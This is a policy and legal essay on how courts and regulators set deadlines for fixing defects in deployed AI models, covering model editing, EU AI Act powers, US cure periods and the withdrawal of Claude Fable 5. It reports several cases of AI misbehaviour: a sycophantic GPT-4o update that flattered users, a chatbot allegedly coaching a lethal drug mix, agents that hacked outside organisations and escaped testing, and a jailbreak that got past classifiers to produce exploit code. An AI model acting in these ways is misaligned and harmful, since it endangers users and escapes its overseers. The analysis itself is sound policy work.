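# Setting remediation deadlines for defects in already deployed AI models

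## What a deadline for repairing a deployed model has to settle

An AI model is software that a developer has trained on data instead of programming line by line. It is a *deployed model* once people outside the developer use it, whether through a website, inside another company's product or as files on their own computers. A *defect* is a property of the model that breaks a legal duty or creates a risk that the law does not accept. A court or regulator that finds a defect in a deployed model has to say how long the provider, the company that offers the model, may take to fix it. This period, from the order to the date by which the defect must be gone, is the *remediation window*.

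For decades, officials have set deadlines for fixing defects in cars and medicines. A carmaker with faulty brakes can usually name the part and estimate how long a replacement will take to make, but the provider of a defective model often cannot identify a faulty part.

Suppose people ask a company's general chatbot 200,000 questions a day about how much of a medicine to take, and three in every thousand answers recommend a dose that could injure the person who asked. The chatbot then gives 600 dangerous answers a day, mixed in with 199,400 sound ones.

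A real lawsuit resembles this invented example. In May 2026 the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, they allege that ChatGPT coached Nelson to mix the herbal drug kratom with Xanax and did not warn him that the combination would probably kill him. They also allege that the chatbot suggested adding Benadryl, according to the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). Besides damages, the parents want the court to pause ChatGPT Health, a newer product that lets users link their medical records to the chatbot. OpenAI has replied that the conversations took place on an earlier version that is no longer available.

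### The model and the service around it

The parents' request and OpenAI's reply concern different things. The advice came from GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI retired in February 2026, three months before the suit. ChatGPT Health is a service, and OpenAI can change the model behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, makes the same distinction between GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

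For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 official and technical documents. They found the existing definitions ambiguous and proposed their own. They define a model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture, which specifies how a computer applies those numbers to an input. A system is one or more models plus an interface and whatever else the provider connects to them. The system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) and any database in which a chatbot looks things up are therefore part of the system, not the model. An output filter is often a small trained model itself, but Sun and colleagues still count it as part of the system around the main model.

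If the chatbot copies the dangerous doses from an outdated table, the provider can replace the table and leave the model alone. If training left wrong doses in the parameters, a new table may not help much. The fault can also lie in the exchange between the chatbot and the user. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an Oxford experiment in which almost 1,300 volunteers put prepared medical scenarios to three chatbots. They named the right condition less than 35 percent of the time and chose the right action about 44 percent of the time. The same models did much better when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. Those models are old now and the figures will have changed, but training a model on more pharmacology would still not fix a defect of that kind. Having the chatbot ask for the patient's weight and age might.

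The location of the defect also determines who can comply with an order. Italy's data protection authority restricted the ChatGPT service in 2023, partly because OpenAI had used personal data for training. OpenAI added disclosures and user rights, and the service resumed. Sun and colleagues point out that the company never said publicly whether it had removed the disputed data from the model or isolated it there. OpenAI controlled both the service and the model. An app company that rents its model from another company could not comply with an order to change the parameters. It could change its own prompts and filters, though, and a court may hold it responsible for those. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's model, of producing obscene material. The court examined how they had altered the system prompt and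 configured the safety constraints.

### Why nobody can correct the faulty line

A programmer who finds 4,000 milligrams in ordinary software where the code should read 400 can correct the number and check what else depends on it, but a language model has no such line to correct. Its developer trains it first on a large body of text and then on examples and feedback, using an algorithm that improves the output through many small changes to the model's parameters. What the model learns about a drug is spread across parameters that also serve other purposes. *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair* (2025) gives this as the reason why faults in large models are hard to locate and why repairs often risk side effects on unrelated behaviour.

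Researchers have nevertheless tried to make small corrections, an approach called model editing. A typical method finds the word in a question that most strongly determines the answer, usually the subject's name, and the layer of the model where that word has the most influence. It then changes the parameters in that layer just enough for the name to lead to the new answer.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine such methods on two small open models. One test item changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited models completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but they gave the same answer when the sentence ended in "is not". All nine methods failed this test on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edit linked a name to a word and largely bypassed the meaning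 of the sentence. A chatbot corrected in this way might name the safe dose of a drug even when someone asks which dose to avoid.

More recent work is somewhat more favorable to editing. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, found that current chat models often apply an edited fact sensibly in more complicated questions, even after an edit by an older method. But with one of those methods, MEMIT, the models also preferred the edited answer to the correct one in 70 to 75 percent of other questions about the same subject. For example, a model whose entry for a drug's dose had been edited could give the dose when asked about side effects. Edits can also add up to general damage. In tests reported in *ManiEdit* (2026), two existing methods drove a small model's accuracy on three standard language tasks to nearly zero after 100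 edits, while the paper's new method kept it within one or two percentage points of the original through 500. That is real progress, but a result on a small model is weak support for a legal deadline that assumes someone can correct the doses by editing the model.

### Filter, retraining, withdrawal

In practice a provider has three main responses.

- An *output filter*, software around the model that blocks certain requests or answers, costs users some harmless answers and leaves the defect in the model, where a reworded question may still reach it.
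- *Retraining*, which means training the model again, wholly or in part, so that its parameters change, costs computing power and a fresh round of testing, and may leave the dangerous ability in place.
- *Withdrawal*, which means ending access to the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, costs every user the whole service and repairs nothing.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) note in *Deployment corrections* that training on human feedback, a standard way of correcting behaviour, steers a model away from certain outputs without directly removing its ability to produce them. *Unlearning* methods aim to remove that ability without retraining the model from scratch. If an earlier version of the model lacks the defect, the provider can also return to that version, which is called a *rollback*.

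The main reason to combine these responses is that they differ in speed, since a filter may take days, retraining months and withdrawal only hours. An *interim measure* is a quick step that reduces harm while the provider prepares something better. A *permanent repair* is a change after which the model or service meets the required standard without the interim measure.

All of this assumes that the provider still controls the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model* and run a copy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that developers cannot recall such models after release. A deadline can bind the company that published the model, but it does not change the copies that other people have downloaded.

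### One day, one month, six months

If the provider of the dosage chatbot has only one day, it will block every question that mentions a medicine and a quantity, or switch the chatbot off, because it could not test a change to the model's parameters in time. This will prevent most of the 600 dangerous answers, but also most of the 199,400 sound ones, and some of the people who relied on those will guess instead.

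With a month, the provider can train the model further on corrected dosage examples and check the results. It may also be tempted to train on the questions it expects an inspector to ask. If the order says only "within one month", the provider can leave the chatbot unchanged until the thirtieth day, by which time it will have given 18,000 dangerous answers.

Six months would let the provider work more thoroughly by tracing the bad doses to their sources in the training data, having pharmacists write the tests and having an outside laboratory run them. But without an interim measure, users would receive about 109,000 dangerous answers in that time. The provider might also have replaced the model by then for commercial reasons, so the order would apply to a version that nobody uses.

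A short deadline can force a poor repair or the loss of a useful service, while a long one leaves people exposed to the defect and rewards delay, because a provider that waits keeps its revenue and postpones its costs. The right balance depends partly on how many people rely on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. They warn that shutting down a model that other companies have built into their products could, in certain industries, cause serious economic harm or deaths. They also list reasons a developer might not correct a model even when it should, including reputation, legal risk and competitors that carry on regardless.

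### What one date leaves open

An official who writes "within thirty days" has usually treated several questions as one: when the harm must be reduced, when the defect itself must be gone, who must prove that it is gone and by what measurement, and what happens if it is not.

When OpenAI repaired a faulty update to GPT-4o on its own timetable, the harm began to fall within hours and the faulty version was gone in about two days, but explaining the cause took longer. The update, fully released on 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company knew by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, and changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours. On 2 May it could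 still offer only an "early assessment" of the cause, and longer-term work was continuing.

The episode also bears on the question of proof. OpenAI had tested the update before release, and both its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. If a regulator had accepted the same tests as its *acceptance test*, the measurement that decides whether a defect counts as repaired, the defective model would have passed.

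Rare defects are even harder to rule out. If an inspector asks the *unrepaired* chatbot a thousand dosage questions, there is about a one in twenty chance that none of the answers will be dangerous.

In the Nelson case, Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project wants ChatGPT Health to stay paused until OpenAI can show its safety through scientific testing and independent oversight. Her demand requires the harm to stop at once and puts the burden of proof on the company, but it sets no date and doesn't define what result would be good enough. A deadline that gives only a date leaves the parties to argue later about what the provider had to achieve and what happens if it fails, and a provider that expects an extension will plan for one.

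### Who sets the date, and what they know

Developers set most deadlines themselves, as OpenAI did, and they know the most because they have the training data, the usage records and the earlier versions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, so even developers do not fully understand their own. They also have a commercial reason to keep much of what they do know private.

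A regulator may be able to demand documents and employ people who can read them, but it starts at a disadvantage because, according to the same report, policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" that applies to deadlines too. Officials who act early may impose a measure that does not work or does harm, while officials who wait for conclusive evidence leave people at risk.

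Courts depend on the parties and their experts for information, and they tend to get it late. Nelson's last exchange with ChatGPT was on 31 May 2025, and the complaint came almost a year later. A court's usual instrument is the *injunction*, an order to do something or stop doing it, backed by penalties. The judge may add a *grace period* before the order takes effect so that the defendant can adapt, but has to estimate its length largely from what the defendant says about its own engineering.

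Legislatures have the least contact with individual models. They write the rules on *recall*, the process in which a manufacturer must notify the owners of a defective product and repair, replace or refund it. Some statutes also grant a *cure period*, time in which a company may correct a violation before an authority can penalise it. Lawmakers may set the length of that period years before the model exists, and the official who later handles the defect may have no power to shorten it.

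## Finding the legal power and the time limits it already contains

Before setting a deadline, an official has to find a law that permits a remediation order, and that law may already contain a time limit. The European Union's AI Act has several provisions on correcting defective systems or models, with time limits ranging from "immediately" to none. American officials have fewer options, because no US law gives an agency a general power to recall an AI model, and the periods in state AI laws mostly postpone penalties.

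For the chatbot that gives 600 dangerous dosage answers a day, the time limit depends on who built it, how the provider markets it and when it came on the market. The provider might have to act at once, within three weeks or within a "reasonable period", or might have no fixed deadline.

### A duty that starts without an order

The strictest wording in the AI Act applies to *high-risk* systems. These are AI systems for sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, and AI in products that already need an outside safety check under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. Under *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think that such a system breaks the Act "shall immediately take the necessary corrective actions". It can bring the system into conformity, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate", and it must tell its distributors and the organisations that use the system. If the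 system also endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

The duty begins when the provider has reason to suspect a fault, even if no official has acted. The provider makes the initial choice among the four responses.

Article 20 does not apply yet, however. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, postponed it along with the other main rules on high-risk systems. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The lawmakers' reason was that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

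Even then, many systems will be exempt. The rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its provider later makes significant changes to its design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This exemption could discourage thorough repairs, because retraining a defective system might count as a significant change and bring in the full set of requirements, while adding a filter probably would not.

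A general chatbot that can answer questions about medicines is probably not high-risk. A version that hospitals buy to calculate doses may well be high-risk, but if so, the 2028 date applies.

### Three weeks, if the authority can use them

Article 79 comes closest to an ordinary remediation window. Under it, national market surveillance authorities, which police unsafe products, evaluate whether AI systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights comply with the Act. If a system does not comply, the authority must without undue delay require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, the authority may choose the deadline, but it can be no longer than 15 working days, or less where another EU product law sets a shorter limit. The provision has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Article 79* in the nonprofit Future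 of Life Institute's online edition of the Act.

Fifteen working days is three weeks, in which the dosage chatbot would give about 12,600 dangerous answers. A provider can install a filter in that time but can rarely retrain a model and test the result. Even if an authority believes a provider's estimate that retraining will take three months, it cannot grant three months. However, Article 79 concerns the *system*, which includes any filter around the model. If the filter makes the chatbot compliant within the three weeks, the provider has met the deadline, and Article 79 does not require it to repair the model afterwards.

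If the operator does not take adequate action in time, the authority must restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system, and notify the Commission and the other member states. They then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the Act bans outright. If nobody objects, the law treats the measure as justified.

The authority needs a breach of the Act as well as a danger, and few rules now apply because lawmakers postponed the high-risk requirements. The bans and some transparency duties remain. One new ban took effect on 2 December 2026, on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and "to correct observed or reported misuse". An authority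 could therefore use the 15-day limit against an image generator that keeps altering photographs to make people appear naked after users have reported the problem. It would struggle to use the limit against the dosage chatbot, because the chatbot's wrong answers are dangerous but probably break none of the rules now in force.

The Act provides for systems that comply with it but are still dangerous. According to the European Commission's *Article 82* page, the authority can require the operator to remove the danger "without undue delay, within a period it may prescribe", with no maximum. But this power applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that lawmakers postponed include those that decide which systems are high-risk.

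### A different clock for ChatGPT

The 15-day limit may not apply to the best-known chatbots. The amending regulation gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own *general-purpose model*, a model that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The office is also solely responsible for a second group, systems that are, or belong to, a very large online platform or search engine, and ChatGPT falls into both groups.

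Under its own procedure, the AI Office first sends the operator preliminary findings and explains what measures it is considering. It may then hold a "structured dialogue", in which the operator can offer commitments. If the office accepts them, it can make them binding and close the case, but it can reopen the case if the operator breaks them or gave misleading information. If it accepts no commitments, it issues a decision ordering the operator to comply "within a reasonable period specified therein". After that it can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the operator's average daily income or turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €5 million a day.

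The amending regulation is not entirely clear about whether the 15 working days also bind the AI Office. The office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority, which would include those in Article 79. But according to the preamble, where lawmakers have spelled out one of these powers specifically for the office, the office may not rely on the general version to avoid the conditions on the specific one. The "reasonable period" rule is therefore more likely to apply to a formal decision by the office. In that case, a small company that builds a dosage app on a rented model would have at most three weeks to correct a breach, while OpenAI could argue about what period is reasonable for the same breach in ChatGPT.

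A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these systems can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the office then has up to four months to say whether it will. The dosage chatbot would give about 73,000 dangerous answers in that time, before any remediation window had begun.

### Powers over the model itself

Everything so far concerns systems. For general-purpose models the relevant provision is Article 93, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it may "request" three kinds of measure from a provider:

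- steps to meet the basic duties of every general-purpose model provider, such as documentation;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

All of them must be "necessary and appropriate", and none has a time limit. The second would be hard to use against the dosage chatbot, because an official would have to show that wrong doses from one product endanger the Union as a whole. The third has no further condition, though a court would presumably expect a strong reason for using it.

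The legal term is "request", but a provider that ignores the rules risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* He compares the Article 93 procedure to EU competition law, because a provider can offer commitments during a structured dialogue and the Commission can make them binding. In practice, this lets the provider propose its own deadline first. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and warns that if early dialogues end in vague assurances, providers will conclude that the office does not want a confrontation. An understaffed office would also struggle to dispute an engineer's estimate that a repair needs six months.

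Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The steps known so far are milder. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents model providers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

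No order to correct or withdraw a model appears to have become public by early December 2026. One may still exist, because the AI Office must publish its non-compliance decisions about systems, but Article 93 contains no such duty for models. The October cases would be weak precedents for a deployed model because the agents escaped during testing, and lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing.

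### ChatGPT's four months

A provider seeking a precedent for a longer deadline might cite the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under that law, the first chatbot on the list. *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has four months, until the end of December, to meet the additional obligations. It must assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to minors, to users' physical and mental well-being and to elections, among other things.

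These four months give OpenAI time to prepare for new duties, which apply because the Commission established that ChatGPT had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission had not found anything wrong with the service, so the period is not a remediation window. Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox joined the list on the same day and received the same four months, although their services have little in common with a chatbot. A uniform period makes sense when companies have to set up risk assessments and hire people to run them. A repair period starts from a known fault that is already hurting people, so its length has to depend on how bad the fault is and how fast someone can reduce the harm. If OpenAI learned tomorrow that ChatGPT was recommending lethal doses, the deadline at the end of December would not justify a delay in fixing it.

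The amending regulation includes a similar period. Providers whose image, audio, video or text generators were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking the output as artificial. Lawmakers wanted to let them adapt "without disrupting the market", which is a reasonable aim for a labelling rule but a poor one for a deadline to fix a dangerous defect.

### American cure periods

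In the United States, an official who wants a defective model off the market has to use a power that lawmakers wrote for another purpose. The Commerce Department did so in June 2026, when it used export controls against Claude Fable 5. Recall statutes cover particular products, such as vehicles. The time limits in state AI laws are cure periods, which do not require the company to limit the harm while they run.

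Colorado's law is the most recent. In May 2026 the state replaced its original AI law with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers software that materially influences important decisions about people in seven fields, including employment, lending and healthcare. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) sets out the enforcement rules. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and must normally give a company notice and 60 days to cure a violation. If the company violates the law knowingly or repeatedly, the attorney general may act without giving notice or time to cure. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation.

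Sixty days suits this law's main requirements, which are that companies notify people before using such software, let them correct wrong data and arrange a human review after an adverse decision. A company can add a missing notice within 60 days without changing a model. The dosage chatbot would give 36,000 dangerous answers in that time, but the law probably does not cover it, because it answers questions rather than deciding who gets healthcare. The exception for knowing violations matters more as a template for other laws. Under such an exception, a provider that has read its own incident reports would not be automatically entitled to the 60 days.

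The Colorado period may also prove unenforceable. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which federal law might override even the narrower act.

Texas also allows 60 days to cure a violation. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (House Bill 149), in force since 1 January 2026, bars the attorney general from suing a company that does so in that time. The company must confirm the cure in writing, document how it achieved it and change its internal policies to prevent a recurrence. Texas has no exception like Colorado's for knowing violations, but its penalties depend on whether a violation can be cured. They are $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an uncurable one. The documentation requirement is useful, but the statute has no acceptance test to check the documents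 against.

US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A 30-day delay on one violation could cost $7.5 million. That gives a small provider a reason to hurry, but a large one might accept the cost. A penalty alone also does not let anyone order a model off the market.

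### Liability for an update that never came

The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets no deadline for fixing defects, but it lets people who suffer injury, damage to property or loss of data claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

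A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Under Article 11 of the directive, it loses that defence if the defect comes from a lack of software updates needed to keep the product safe and the manufacturer controlled those updates. The provider of a hosted chatbot controls them completely. If doctors lower the safe dose of a drug in 2027 and the chatbot keeps recommending the old one, the provider cannot use that defence by showing that the answer was correct at launch.

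Under the directive, a court decides whether a missing update made a product defective only after someone has been hurt. The directive does not itself require anyone to issue an update, and no official can use it to order one. It also does not cover models that went on the market before its starting date, so a model from November 2026 stays under the old directive of 1985. However, the preamble treats a substantial modification, such as a major software update, as a new entry to the market, so here too a thorough repair can move a provider into a stricter regime.

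*Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, Tsalidis's model bill for American state legislatures, would similarly treat the most capable AI models as products under state liability law. A court would consider, among many other factors, whether the developer had processes for "timely investigation, mitigation, model update, or withdrawal". The bill does not define "timely" or create a power of recall. It would, however, require developers to keep test results and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could assume that any missing records would have hurt the developer's case. These records would help officials setting deadlines as much as claimants seeking damages.

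### How useful is "immediately"?

The best argument for "immediately" is that it leaves nothing to bargain over. A provider given a fixed period can wait until the last day to act, and one given a "reasonable" period can spend weeks discussing what is reasonable. Article 20 would allow neither delay. Under this standard, the official also does not have to estimate how long an unfamiliar repair will take. The provider can always comply, because it can disable the system.

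The argument against "immediately" is that it gives no guidance when a repair takes months. A provider that must act immediately but cannot retrain immediately might switch off the whole chatbot, including the parts that work. Or it might install a weak filter, start retraining and claim that this was immediate enough. "As appropriate" leaves room for that claim, so the argument over timing is only postponed until the case reaches a judge, who has no date to measure the delay against. A duty that begins with suspicion may also discourage providers from looking for faults, although the phrase "have reason to consider" limits how far they can use ignorance as an excuse.

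"Immediately" is therefore a suitable deadline for an interim measure but not for a permanent repair. The 15 working days in Article 79 have much the same weakness, because that is enough time to add a filter but not to do most retraining. Only the more open-ended powers, such as the AI Office's "reasonable period", allow a separate, later deadline for the repair, and the official has to work out how long that should be.

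| Power | Trigger | Time limit | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 (from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028) | Provider has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act | Immediately | None needed; the duty falls on the provider |
| AI Act, Article 79 | System is dangerous and breaks the Act | At most 15 working days | National market surveillance authority |
| AI Act, Article 82 (in practice, once the high-risk rules apply) | High-risk system complies but is still dangerous | Whatever the authority prescribes | National market surveillance authority |
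| AI Act, Article 75c | Breach by a system under the AI Office's supervision | "Reasonable period" stated in the decision | AI Office |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Breach of basic model duties, serious concern of systemic risk, or need to restrict or withdraw the model | None | European Commission |
| Digital Services Act, designation | More than 45 million monthly users in the EU | Four months, to meet new duties | European Commission |
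| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Notice of a violation | 60 days to cure; not guaranteed for knowing or repeated violations | State attorney general |
| Texas House Bill 149 | Notice of a violation | 60 days to cure | State attorney general |
| Product Liability Directive (products marketed after 9 December 2026) | Harm from a defective product, including one that lacked a safety update | None; a court judges afterwards | National courts |

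## Deciding whether the model may stay in service during the repair

An official who can order a repair must also decide what happens to the model in the meantime. The dosage chatbot gives 25 dangerous answers an hour, and finding out why may take days. The official can leave it in service under an interim measure or have it withdrawn.

In June 2026 the US government forced the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, about a day after senior officials first heard of a possible fault. The model returned less than three weeks later with a better filter. The case shows how fast a withdrawal can happen and how hard it is to judge a fault's severity on the day someone reports it.

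### Five kinds of interim measure

O'Brien and colleagues sort the available measures into five groups, which a provider can combine. The table applies them to the dosage chatbot.

| Measure | Example for the dosage chatbot | Effect on people who depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Only verified hospitals and pharmacists keep access | Verified users notice nothing; everyone else loses the service |
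| Limit how often people can use it | A cap on questions per user per hour | Occasional users notice little; apps that send many requests may fail |
| Restrict features or capabilities | A filter blocks answers that contain a dose | People who ask about doses get no answer; other questions work |
| Restrict uses | The provider bans the model from clinical products | Companies in that field must find another model |
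| Shut the model down | The provider removes it from the market | Everyone loses everything, and products built on the model may break |

The right measure depends on how the harm arises. A cap on use suits harms that grow with volume, such as mass-produced misinformation, but does little about the dosage chatbot, because a single answer can injure someone. Restricting who can use the model works against deliberate misuse if the provider can tell its users apart. O'Brien and colleagues note that this is harder when people reach the model through another company's app.

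They also work through two invented incidents. In the first, people use a model to run a political destabilisation campaign, and the company cuts the number of requests allowed per hour for everyone except customers it had already approved as safety-critical, such as emergency services. In the second, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers leaving approved customers connected but concludes that the attackers could break into their accounts, so it moves safety-critical customers to weaker models or human operators and then shuts the model down for everyone. Both plans depend on preparation, because a hospital that asks for an exemption on the day of the shutdown will probably have to wait along with everyone else.

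An official who compares withdrawal only with doing nothing will overestimate its benefit. Suppose a crude filter on the dosage chatbot stops 95 percent of the dangerous answers and 20 percent of the sound ones, leaving 30 dangerous answers and 159,520 sound ones a day. Withdrawal then eliminates about 5,300 sound answers for each dangerous one it prevents, compared with about 330 without the filter. Withdrawal may still be right if the remaining 30 could kill, but the official should know the higher figure before deciding.

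### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of vetted organisations could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that included classifiers, which are filters that block requests and answers that could help an attacker. Anthropic set these classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

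By Thursday 11 June, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The government learned of the finding when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

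Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Herrera and Nolan also report a 90-minute deadline, but they say Anthropic could either fix the jailbreak or remove the models. The option of a fix would have made the demand much milder only if officials were willing to accept a rougher measure than a new classifier, which a company could hardly train and test in 90 minutes.

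The written order came at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after that deadline would have expired. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model without a government licence, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow potential jailbreak.

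Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday. The talks had ended by Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place, according to Herrera and Nolan. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because its users were vetted organisations. O'Brien and colleagues recommend preparing this kind of exemption in advance, but it came two weeks late. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards also revealed little about Mythos 5, whose users already had access to most of what those safeguards blocked. Officials did have a separate concern about Mythos, having learned some weeks earlier that Anthropic had given an earlier version to a foreign telecom company they suspected of links to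 China. A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic ended that access when asked.

### What the repair changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so the user still gets an answer, though it may be worse.

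In exchange, the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish how many more. An official who accepts a repair like this needs that figure as much as the 99 percent blocking rate, because a filter can reach almost any blocking rate by refusing enough requests.

The repair changed only the software around Fable 5, not the model's parameters. The withdrawal gave Anthropic time to improve a filter, but a cruder filter might have been possible on the Friday afternoon. Anthropic says it can adjust the size of the safety margin, so it could perhaps have blocked nearly all security-related requests, or sent them to Opus 4.8, while it trained the new classifier. That would have annoyed programmers, but most users would have kept access to the model. There is no public sign that either side proposed this.

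### Why each side thought it was right

Officials had reasons to be alarmed. Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards, and a large technology company had reported a way past them. Axios' *They screwed us* quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who described Anthropic's initial position as "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the company had refused to fix it or pull the model. If Sacks was right about the danger, withdrawing the model for a few weeks would do little harm by comparison.

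A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue. Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security and an outside expert who read Amazon's report, agreed with it. She told Axios that the official reaction was "way out of line" with what Amazon had found. She said the researchers had asked the kind of question that people defending their own systems need to ask.

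Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. This finding is awkward for the officials because the old safeguards were in place when their department issued the order.

The published evidence favours Anthropic on how serious the finding was, though it doesn't show that the company handled the report well. A developer that dismisses a warning from a credible partner gives officials little reason to trust its next assurance. Gleave describes this as a common problem in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*. He leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release, and says the developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards and never guarantee that they will act.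 On 12 June the officials had two conflicting assessments, one from the company whose product was at stake, and no established way to get a third quickly.

### An export order for a safety fault

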